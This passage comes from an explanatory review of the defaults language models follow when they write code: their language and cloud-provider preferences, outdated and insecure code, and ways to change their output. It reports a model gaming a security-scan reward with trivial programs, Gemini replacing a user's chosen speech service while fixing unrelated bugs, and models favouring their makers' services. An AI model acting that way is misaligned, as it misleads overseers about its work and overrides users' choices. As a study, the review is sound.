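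All five models did far worse in Erlang and Racket than in the popular languages, though the size of the gap is less certain. For DeepSeek-V3, Gu and colleagues report an average difference of 44.8 percentage points between five popular languages and a group of Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket, but their own pass rates give a difference of 28 points. Nearly all of that comes from Erlang and Racket, because the average pass rate for Go and Rust is 74%, only two points below that of the popular group.

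GPT-4o-mini was tested in both this study and the audit of default choices, so we can check whether its preference for Python reflects its ability. It did equally well in C++ and Python but wrote all 100 versions of the trading platform in Python, so ability does not seem to explain the choice, though its low score in Rust could justify avoiding that language. The comparison is rough because short puzzles and whole projects need different skills.

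Popularity does not fully explain the pass rates either. Erlang has more well-known projects than Racket, yet four of the five models did worse in Erlang. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 3,011 puzzles in Erlang, and 97% of its Erlang programs failed to compile. The models may not have learned Erlang's syntax, or LeetCode may require a format that the prompt did not explain. Many LeetCode puzzles also have published solutions in the popular languages, so some of the models' advantage in those languages could come from memorised answers.

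Another benchmark gives nearly the opposite ranking. *Why Elixir Is the Best Language for LLMs* (Davenport, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, describes results from AutoCodeBench, Tencent's set of about 196 problems in each of 20 languages. Between them, more than 30 models solved 97.5% of the problems in Elixir, a language with little public code, and 88.3% of those in Racket. Python came last with 63.3%. However, each language has its own problems, so the Python ones may be harder. The LeetCode puzzles allow a fairer comparison because they are the same in every language.

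Newer models seem to do extra work when they write in unfamiliar programming languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* tested five recent models on problems of matched difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The models worked as agents, so they could run their code and try again. The number of tokens they needed varied consistently between languages. In unfamiliar ones, the agents repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile, and sometimes worked out a solution in Python first.

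Gu and colleagues found that AI coding tools also did worse with less established frameworks, which are libraries that provide the skeleton of an application. They had the tools build 17 common applications, such as a ticket-booking site, with six combinations of frameworks. A person helped only by passing error messages back to the tool. Established combinations such as React with Express usually worked within one to three attempts, while many applications that used Svelte with FastAPI took more than five attempts or never worked. In other tasks, code that used mainstream technologies needed one or two rounds of correction, while code that used niche ones often needed five to ten.

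Popularity is hard to define here. In the researchers' figures, FastAPI has more GitHub stars than Django or Spring Boot, both from the successful combinations, but it appears less often on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Newer frameworks may also change more often or have less helpful error messages, which would slow people down too.

### Cloud providers

Choosing a cloud service commits the user to a particular company. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined seven models' choices in 30 situations that call for an outside service or library. They sampled each request for new code 20 times and measured concentration with the Gini index, finding a median of 0.80. The index is zero when all providers appear equally often and approaches one when a single provider dominates a long list.

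The index depends on how many providers are on the list. If one provider gets 90% of the choices and the others share the rest equally, the index is 0.4 with two providers and 0.8 with ten. The shares are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs, and across all seven models the figure was over 78.7%. The prompts asked for open-source services, but Zhang, Zhai and colleagues describe Google's speech recognition as a paid one.

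The models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's service, although the only fault was some missing variables. GPT-3.5 fixed the same program without changing the service.

Google makes Gemini, so that example could suggest that models favour their makers' products. But DeepSeek has no such link to Google and chose its services almost every time, which points to a preference shared by many models. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, separate the two effects by subtraction:

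$$\text{bias} = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{controls}}$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is how often a model uses services from its maker or its maker's close partner, and $p_{\text{controls}}$ is how often three unconnected control models (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast) use those services for the same tasks. If an Amazon model used Amazon's services 50% of the time and the controls did so 40% of the time, the bias would be ten percentage points.

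The VIBench benchmark has 20 scenarios in which several providers offer comparable services. In single requests, six of the ten models connected to providers showed a significant bias towards those providers. When models worked as agents to build a set of ten files, all seven connected models tested showed this bias, and for six of them it was significantly larger than in single requests.

| Model and provider | Bias in single requests (percentage points) | Bias as an agent (percentage points) |
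|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | below zero | +16.3 |

Showing the models a list of alternatives did not consistently reduce the bias. In the agent tests, the models tended to keep using the provider they chose first. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file 75.6% of the time, and when it did, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in four later files that did unrelated jobs. For example, a program that sends messages might later need to translate text, which any provider's service could do.

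Staying with one provider can be sensible because it means one account and one bill. Catal and colleagues therefore compared the connected models with controls that had started with the same provider. Four of the five models they could compare stayed with it 30 to 47 percentage points more often than the controls. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not differ clearly from the controls.

This design largely removes the effect of a provider's general popularity, because that popularity should affect the controls too. It does not show where the extra preference comes from. A company might train its model on more of its own documentation, or use its own services in fine-tuning examples, without intending to promote them. Catal and colleagues make no claim about intent.

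### Claude Code's choices

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's coding agent by the research group Amplifying. The agent can install tools as well as suggest them. The researchers gave it requests like "add user authentication" in four small starter projects, without naming a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each answered every request three times. The researchers could identify one main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

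Some choices hardly varied. The agent picked GitHub Actions in 94% of responses about automated testing and release, and Stripe in 91% of those about payments. But in 12% of all responses with a main choice, it wrote its own code instead of using an existing product. It did this in 69% of responses about feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on only for some users.

The models rarely chose several widely used tools. Redux, a well-known library for keeping track of data in web applications, was never the main choice in 88 responses, although the models mentioned it 23 times. They chose the newer Zustand in 65% of the responses. Newer models tended to choose newer tools. Among database libraries for one JavaScript project, Prisma's share fell from 79% with Sonnet 4.5 to 40% with Opus 4.5 and zero with Opus 4.6, and Drizzle took its place.

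These percentages come from small samples. Each model gave at most 15 answers about database libraries in that project, from five wordings repeated three times. On average, rephrasing a request changed the top tool about a quarter of the time. Claude Code also extracted the choices from its own responses, which could introduce errors in its favour or against particular tools. Existing code largely determined some choices, such as using FastAPI in a project that already ran on it. All three models come from one company, which has since released newer ones.

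### Does popularity explain the choice?

Evidence that a model picks popular tools is not enough to show that it copies its training data, though studies of default choices often make that inference. Popular libraries tend to have better documentation, more users who report faults and more programmers who can maintain the resulting code. An experienced programmer might choose the same library for those reasons, without counting how often others use it.

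The mix of code on GitHub does not seem to explain the models' preference for Python. Twist and colleagues note that Python did not have the most contributors there until 2024, and that an even sample of GitHub code would be more balanced across languages than the models' choices. They suspect that model developers include extra Python in the training data or encourage its use in post-training.

Post-training may also have exaggerated a milder preference in the data. If half of the comparable programs in the data are in Python and two other languages have a quarter each, raising each share to the sixth power and rescaling, as in the earlier example of three jokes, would increase Python's share to 97%. The comparable programs are those that follow a short request in plain English, and Python may be far more common among them than on GitHub as a whole.

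Benchmarks may add to the effect. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-LCB* that LiveCodeBench, a widely used coding test, covers only Python. A developer who wants a high score has a reason to train on Python problems. If reinforcement learning then rewards only programs that pass Python tests, it makes the model more likely to choose Python, whatever Python's share of the original data.

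Claude Code's choices are harder to explain by the amount of existing code. The web still contains years of code that uses Redux, so a model that matched its frequency should choose Redux at least sometimes. Ong and Vikati think more recent training data caused the shift towards newer tools. They also say the three models share the same base training data, which would point to post-training instead. Anthropic has not published the data that could settle this.

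The explanations predict different results, which researchers could check on open models such as OLMo:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Matching the data | The base model and the assistant use each tool about as often as similar programs in the training data do |
| Exaggerating the data | The most common tool in the data stays the favourite, but its share grows during post-training |
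| A preference from post-training | The favourite changes after a particular stage |
| Choosing the better tool | The choice changes with the needs of the task, and programs with the chosen tool do better in tests |

Programmers adopt good tools, which makes those tools common in the training data, so a model that only matched frequencies would still often choose well. To separate quality from familiarity, researchers could give a model the documentation of two libraries with the names swapped. A model that chooses based on the documentation should choose the better library under its new name, while one that relies on familiarity should choose the name it has seen most often. Researchers could also run a more expensive test, training two copies of a model on data that differ only in how often one library appears and comparing how often each copy chooses it.

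Neither test would show whether a model can use a less common tool when asked. The older models in the audit never chose Rust by themselves, yet *Fast and Hard Code* (Ronacher, 2026) describes developers new to Rust who now ship programs in it with AI help.

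## Checking generated code for outdated and insecure practices

A model has to choose how to use a library as well as which one to use, and some of the most common ways in public code are out of date or unsafe. For instance, programs written for Python 2 often fetched web pages with a module called urllib2, which Python 3 does not have. If a model writes "import urllib2" today, the program fails at that line.

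### Tracing a habit from the data to the output

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code. It illustrates the link with two short programs. One, from the training data, uses urllib2 to look up the weather, and the other, written by a model, uses it in the same way to look up a share price.

When generated code resembles outdated code in the training data, the resemblance suggests that the model learned the pattern from that data. To test this, researchers can count how often urllib2 and its modern replacement, urllib.request, appear in the corpus. They then give the model tasks that need one or the other and count how often it uses each. Finally, they delete or rewrite the old calls in the corpus, train a second copy of the model on the altered data with everything else unchanged, and repeat the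 tasks.

Only retraining the model on a corpus without the flawed code shows whether that code causes the model's flaws. Suppose 30% of the relevant programs in the corpus use urllib2, and so do 30% of the programs the model writes. The rates could match because 30% of the prompts contain old code for the model to continue. With other flaws, models and people might make the same mistake independently, since leaving out a safety check is less work than writing one. If the retrained model's rate falls to 2% on the same prompts, neither explanation accounts for the drop.

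### Deprecated interfaces

Developers of a library mark a function as deprecated when they want people to stop using it, usually because they have written a replacement and plan to remove the old version. For *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. One pair comes from the machine-learning library PyTorch, which replaced torch.lstsq with torch.linalg.lstsq in 2021.

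The researchers found 9,022 functions in public code that used the deprecated version of a call and 19,103 that used the replacement. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. The table shows how often five of the models chose the deprecated version, as a percentage of the completions that used either version.

| Model | In outdated code | In up-to-date code | Overall |
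|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 90.0 | 11.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 69.7 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 79.4 | 17.0 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.9 | 12.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7 | 17.8 | 37.4 |

The prompts came from the same collection in which 32% of the functions used the deprecated version. A model that simply continued each program in its author's style would therefore use the deprecated version about 32% of the time overall, whatever the frequencies in its training data. Overall rates close to 32% are consistent with frequency matching, but they aren't enough to show it.

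The separate rates are more informative because they show that the surrounding code largely determines which version a model uses. The 9 to 18% rate in up-to-date code is better evidence of a tendency to use the outdated version, since the human authors had used the replacement there. The rates exclude most completions, because the models used either version in only 9 to 23% of them.

Rates also varied between libraries, from about 20% or less for NumPy to 50–70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have the most trouble when developers have only moved a function, as with lstsq, because the code around it looks the same before and after the move. They did not retrain any model, and they used public code as a stand-in for training data they could not always inspect.

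Some generated code is outdated because programming interfaces changed after the model's training cut-off. He et al. cite RustEvo², a test of Rust interfaces in which models solved 56.1% of tasks within their prior knowledge and 32.5% of those outside it. But a cut-off can't explain the use of urllib2, because Python 3, which replaced that module, came out in 2008, long before any of these models.

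### How often generated code is insecure

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, give an example from their tests of seven AI tools. They asked for a web page that opens an image named in the address. The code from Google's Gemini passed the name unchecked to the command that opens files, so a visitor could ask for "../../etc/passwd" and read a system file. The code from IBM's watsonx used a function that opens files only from the image folder. Both programs would pass a test that requests only ordinary images.

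In the best-known early study, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in 89 scenarios covering 18 types of security weakness and found that about 40% of its programs were vulnerable. They built the scenarios around known weaknesses, so the figure does not apply to everyday code.

Later studies also choose risky tasks, but they differ in how they detect flaws. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) combined simple pattern matching with a solver that searches for an input that triggers the flaw. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) ran each program and counted those that passed every functional test but failed a security test. *SecReason* (2026) used the same measure for six reasoning models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six coding agents 450 larger tasks and replayed real attacks against the resulting code.

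| Study | Models | Tasks | Insecure programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | Seven, from Gemini 2.5 Flash (lowest) to GPT-4o (highest) | 500 risky requests | 48–62% of all programs |
| Rahman and colleagues | 11 open models | 899 short tasks | 24–60% of working programs |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 80 short tasks | 6% of working programs |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 short tasks | 8% of working programs |
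| *SecReason* | Six reasoning models | CWEval, a set of short tasks | 13–36% of working programs |
| Wu, Ge and colleagues | Six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 450 tasks from real projects | At least 66% of working programs |

The last figure is a lower bound calculated from the published ranges. Depending on the agent, 73.6 to 91.3% of programs worked, but only 16.4 to 25.1% worked and were secure. Claude Fable 5 had the best result.

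Two of these studies include GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, 8% of its working programs were insecure, and in the other, at least 66% were. The tasks probably account for most of that difference. Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the model only 6%. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its overall rate unless other models have done the same tasks.

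Wu, Ge and colleagues built their tasks from 150 vulnerabilities in real software and favoured large projects with complicated fixes. They also confirmed that the original code failed their security tests, so the human programmers who wrote it would have scored zero. The agents' low scores show that they often make the same kinds of mistakes as people, but not that they write less secure code than people do.

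Few studies compare models directly with people, and those that do involve older models. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes one in which GPT-4o's C solutions to programming puzzles had 11.2% more security issues than human solutions, often because they lacked defensive checks. Morkonda and colleagues cite another that found models and people roughly equal.

The figures from Blain and Noiseux need particular caution. The two researchers founded the security company whose tool checked the programs. The tool found a triggering input for about 30% of the programs, fewer than it flagged as vulnerable. Many of these flaws are multiplications that overflow when a program calculates how much memory to reserve. The tool assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers use 64 bits for this calculation, so the same input would often be harmless on them. Still, six of seven selected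 flaws caused real faults when the researchers ran the programs.

Models repeat insecure answers, just as they repeat the metaphors and library choices in earlier sections. For 86% of the insecure working programs in Rahman and colleagues' study, the same model's other attempts at the task were all insecure too. Only 37% of all working programs were insecure, so by chance even a single other attempt would be insecure only about 37% of the time. If a model's first program is insecure, asking the same model again is therefore unlikely to produce a safe version.

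### Retraining on cleaned data

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether bad patterns in training code cause bad patterns in generated code. They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions and scanned them with Semgrep, a program that looks for known bad patterns. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on all the functions and another on only those that passed the scan. Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions.

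| | Training data before cleaning | Model trained on all data | Model trained on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a quality issue | 4.98% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 0.84% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Benchmark problems solved (HumanEval) | – | 51% | 50% |

After retraining on cleaned data, the model produced less than half as many quality issues and solved about as many problems as before. Syntax errors hardly changed, although the cleaning had removed those too. They were also over eight times as common in the model's output as in the original training data, which suggests that the model did not learn most of them from the data. Retraining can show which problems a model learned from its data and which it would produce anyway.

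Even some of the quality issues were not copied from the training data. The model often wrote "if" statements whose two branches did the same thing, which human programmers rarely do.

The study's counts imply that security issues fell by about 45%, less than the 69% drop in all issues. One possible reason is that the model had already seen insecure code in its pre-training data, which the researchers could not clean. They also used Semgrep both to filter the data and to score the output, so the result covers only patterns that Semgrep detects. Any flaws it missed would have stayed in the training data and not been counted in the output.

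He and colleagues gather other experiments that changed the data:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Filtering out programs that do not compile | More correct programs, with the model design and amount of training held fixed |
| Using hand-checked security fixes in place of an unchecked set about 19 times as large | More secure and more correct programs |
| Rewriting programs in a better style | Larger gains than filtering on one group of benchmarks, but automatic renaming cost about ten points on another |
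| Restructuring programs and correcting mismatched descriptions | No significant overall improvement |
| Raising the share of examples that use a single library function | Performance rose, peaked at a ratio of eight to two, then fell |

In these experiments, removing a specific defect tends to work better than general tidying. Hand-checked fixes produced the strongest security result. Livshits reports that they raised the share of secure programs written by one small model from 59% to 92%, though later work warned that this method can make programs less correct. Improta and colleagues also describe an experiment in which increasing the number of vulnerable functions in a small fine-tuning set produced more vulnerable output.

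Most of the evidence concerns whether programs work. He et al. counted 101 links between training data and output in the literature, and 61 of them involve correctness. They note that few studies change one property of the data while holding everything else constant.

### Copying from the code nearby

Coding agents read the project they are working on, so they can also pick up bad practices from it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

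In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, coding agents had to fill in code where a memory flaw had once occurred. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. Every agent did worse in the insecure version, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web application beside unrelated ones. Having insecure applications alongside lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points, compared with having no other applications there.

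The agents seem to copy particular patterns, not just a careless style. When the neighbouring applications had flaws that could not occur in the new one, the new one's security changed little. The same behaviour made older models use deprecated functions in outdated code, but this experiment shows that the context caused it. The experiment changed only the project, so it does not show what role the training data played.

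### Other explanations for insecure code

Most of these prompts never mention security, so the models might just be doing what the user asked. Blain and Noiseux tested this by telling five models to follow security best practice on 50 requests. The share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250, which could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues found that security hints helped newer agents but did not stop them from copying flaws.

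A missing instruction matters more when the secure answer depends on a rule that only the user knows, such as who may see a file. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that agents almost never handled such cases securely. These failures are weak evidence that the agents have bad coding habits, because even a careful programmer would have had to ask what the rule was.

Reinforcement learning may add to the problem. If training rewards programs for passing functional tests, the unsafe image page gets the same reward as the safe one. But early Copilot wrote insecure code before such training was common, so these rewards cannot be the only cause. He and colleagues describe a method called REAL that also rewards programs for passing a scan for selected flaws. When the scan was the only source of reward, the model wrote trivial programs that did not do the job. Combining it with functional tests reduced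 this problem. Researchers could measure how much ordinary test rewards contribute by running the same security tests on an open model before and after reinforcement learning.

### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

Models might also write insecure code because they lack knowledge of secure coding. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoK* with 6,382 questions based on two catalogues of secure-coding rules. Models scored far above chance, and those that scored higher also tended to write more secure programs. Yet models often failed to apply rules even when they had the relevant knowledge, and some programs included the recommended defence but were still vulnerable to the attack.

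Models can also find many of the flaws in their own code. In a test by Blain and Noiseux, models reviewed 89 vulnerable programs they had written and identified 70 as vulnerable. In 69.9% of cases in Sun and colleagues' study, newer agents identified the flaw they had just introduced. When the agents were asked instead why they had written the code that way, their explanation in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations can be wrong, but the comparison between secure and insecure projects supports this one.

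These recognition rates are probably too high, because every program under review was flawed, and a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Rahman and colleagues also included secure programs. At a false alarm rate of 12%, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the insecure programs, which came from six other models. Some security tests enforced limits that the task had never stated, so no reviewer could have caught every failure. When GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the statements in programs with a confirmed flaw, it put the vulnerable one first 70% of the time, compared with 8% for a random order.

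A lack of security knowledge explains only some of the insecure code that models write, since they also produce flaws they can identify. This resembles the gap between the programming languages models recommend and those they use, and it may have the same cause. Public example programs often leave out safety checks, while articles and bug reports describe the missing checks.

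## Changing a model's default answers with prompts, context and training

A model can give answers other than its default. For example, it can recommend C++ for a program and then write it in Python, or spot a flaw in code it has just written. The four main ways to get a different answer, from least to most effort, are changing the sampling settings, rewording the prompt, changing the material the model works from, and training the model again.

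The basic check for all four is to compare the variety of the answers before and after the change, and to score their quality separately because errors also add variety.

### Sampling settings

A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a larger share, but too high a temperature produces nonsense. Min-p sampling is meant to limit the damage. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, describe it as a cut-off that depends on how confident the model is. After the temperature has reshaped the probabilities, the program keeps a token $v$ only if

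$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is a setting, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to one.

In one example, the model completes a sentence about rainbows, which come from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3, where "water" gets 3.4%. With a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.1, the cut-off at temperature 3 is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, with probabilities of 81% and 19% after rescaling. In a story where the most likely next word has a probability of only 11.9% at temperature 3, the cut-off falls to about 1.2%, so many more words remain.

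Min-p can only remove options, so at any given temperature it leaves fewer choices for each token than unrestricted sampling does. Any extra variety has to come from the higher temperature that min-p makes usable. The table shows how much accuracy one small model, Mistral 7B, loses at higher temperatures on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Sampling rule | Temperature 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
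|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p reduces the loss of accuracy at high temperatures, but the model still loses about half its accuracy between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.5. Comparing samplers at the same temperature also favors min-p, since nobody would use the other two rules at 1.5. A fairer test would adjust each sampler until their outputs were equal in quality and then compare how varied those outputs were.

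In Jiang and colleagues' Hivemind study, answers to open-ended prompts stayed much alike even with min-p sampling at a very high temperature of 2 and a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.1. Extreme similarity became rarer, but 81% of pairs of answers still had an embedding similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8. These figures overstate how alike the answers were, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that 54 to 61% of pairs with different ideas also score above 0.7.

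This may be because the min-p formula, with a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.1, deletes every token that has less than a tenth of the leading token's probability. Some of the instruction-tuned models described earlier favoured one option so strongly that min-p would remove the alternative even at a temperature of 2.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who trace mode collapse to annotators' preference for familiar text, propose a remedy that needs only a different prompt. They call it verbalized sampling, and it works as follows:

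1. The prompt asks for five answers, each with a probability. It tells the model to sample from the full range of possible answers, or only from unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.
2. The model writes five answers and a number for each. The numbers are part of the generated text, and differ from the token probabilities that the sampling program uses.
3. The user keeps all five answers or picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
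4. Anyone who needs more answers repeats the request, because quality drops when a single request asks for too many.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to each kind of request. When asked to "tell me a joke about coffee", it gives one stock joke, but when asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives a spread of jokes that may come close to the range it learned in pre-training.

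They tested this by asking for US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a public training corpus, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12. A direct request mostly produced California.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much embedding diversity as direct requests. The comparison used 30 answers per prompt from each method, and the models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ideas changed as well as the wording. When asked directly for a story that starts "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote stories about a friend who emails that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

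Verbalized sampling also recovered much of the variety that Tülu 3 had lost in post-training. After preference tuning, it produced poems with about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct requests. Post-training therefore made most of the alternatives rare in answers to ordinary requests but did not erase them.

It is less clear how much the probabilities add beyond asking for several answers. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

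| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for five at once produced nearly all the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities didn't consistently help on simple questions with many correct answers. When a plain prompt asked GPT-4o for all the answers, its first 100 covered 92.8% of the correct ones. Coverage fell to 87.2% when that prompt also asked for probabilities, and was 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. With a small Llama model, the three figures were 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3%. Asking for probabilities seems to help more with stories and poems than with lists of facts.

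Verbalized sampling takes more time and tokens, since the model writes five stories for a user who may want only one. According to an AI judge, the basic method lowered the quality of poems, though less in larger models. Variants that added step-by-step thinking or follow-up requests avoided this drop and improved the larger models' poems. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

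A model that scores high for variety within one reply might still give different users similar answers. When it writes five stories in one reply, it can avoid repeating itself because the earlier stories are in its context, but two people who send the same request might receive much the same five. To measure similarity between users, researchers could pick one answer at random from each of many separate replies and compare those.

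### Rewording a single request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a few extra words are enough. They took the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic and wrote five other versions before seeing any results. These asked for:

- a creative metaphor
- an original and memorable one without clichés
- one inspired by an unexpected domain
- one by a poet known for startling imagery
- something other than what most language models would produce

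The experiment covered 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 answers for each combination of topic, model and wording. Schaeffer and colleagues used several measures of embedding diversity, including effective rank, which estimates the number of independent directions in which the answers differ. Each new wording produced more diverse answers than the original in about 80 to 92% of comparisons. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models' pooled answers. It also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers do not explain the result.

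The number of ideas changed less clearly. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, according to a labelling model. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The count may also have missed some new ideas, because it included only those that appeared in at least ten of the 100 labelled answers. The share of unclassified answers roughly doubled, to between 39 and 45%, and these could contain rare ideas, vague writing or both.

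Rewording also increased the variation within each model's answers more than it increased the differences between models. On one of the three measures, the differences between models did not grow. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the quality of the new metaphors, so it is unknown whether rewording made them worse.

### Existing code and written rules

A coding agent can copy flaws from the project it works on, and that project can also override the agent's default choices. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to extend a small web application for tracking tasks and projects by adding a function that looks up one task. The researchers identified six choices in which either option would work, and wrote tests that accepted both. They ran 5,625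 trials, 15 for each combination of conditions.

| Choice | Agents' default | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Task's ID | a number, 1 | text, "1" |
| Field names | project_id | projectId |
| Names of yes-or-no fields | completed | is_completed |
| Form of the reply | the data alone | the data inside a wrapper |
| Handling a missing task | return an error on the spot | pass the error to a central handler |
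| Finding a priority's label | a lookup table | a chain of "if" statements |

The researchers first deleted all the existing functions of this kind, so that the agents had no examples to follow. All four agents had the same six defaults, and chose them in 359 of 360 trials. In each case the default was the most direct way to write the code. Next, the researchers restored the functions and changed them all to use the other option. Even with defaults this strong, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials.

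This result is partly due to the agents' instructions to follow the conventions of the existing code, which the instructions did not specify. The result therefore shows that agents can find and apply a convention, but not how strongly the code alone would have influenced them.

The location of the examples mattered more than their number. Three of the existing files dealt with tasks, as the new function did, and three dealt with projects. In the next table, the files in the first column used one option and all the other files used the alternative.

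| Files that used the option | Trials in which agents adopted it |
|---|---|
| One of the three task files | 21% |
| Two of the three task files | 49% |
| All three task files | 96% |
| All three project files | 4% |

Sonnet followed the task files even though the conflicting project files were in its context in all 45 trials where those files used text IDs. In 22 of these trials, its working notes discussed the conflict. Among the task files, where an example appeared could matter more than how many examples there were. When Sonnet chose field names, one example in the file that lists tasks changed its choice in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in the other files never did. Position had no clear effect on Opus in the test it took. The researchers don't know why the file that lists tasks had such influence, or whether the agents followed the task files because of their subject or their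 place in the project.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for the best way to make an agent depart from the existing code. They tested two agents on two of the choices, with every existing function going against the option they wanted. The written rule named that option and said it took precedence over the existing code. The code example only showed what the option looked like.

| Guidance | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol | Total |
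|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 8 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

A trial counted as a success only if the code also passed the tests. Only the rule included a statement about priority, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using words rather than code. A code example labelled as taking precedence might have worked as well.

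Users do not need to repeat a rule in every request. Both agents load an instruction file, called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of a session, and they followed a rule placed there in all 60 trials. The researchers repeated this test in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, asking for the wrapped form of reply where the existing code returned the data alone. The agents used the wrapped form in 117 of 120 trials with the rule, compared with 0 of 120 without it. In the main experiment, 238 of 240 programs passed the tests, so the guidance did not make the code less likely to work. The tests could not show whether the agent had followed a rule, so the researchers inspected the code to find out.

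These rules were easy to follow because each named one exact choice. In the tests described earlier, an instruction to follow security best practice hardly reduced the number of vulnerable programs. Agents may also reinforce their own defaults. In an empty project, the first function follows the default, and in later sessions the agent finds that function and copies it.

### Whether the remedy has to come from training

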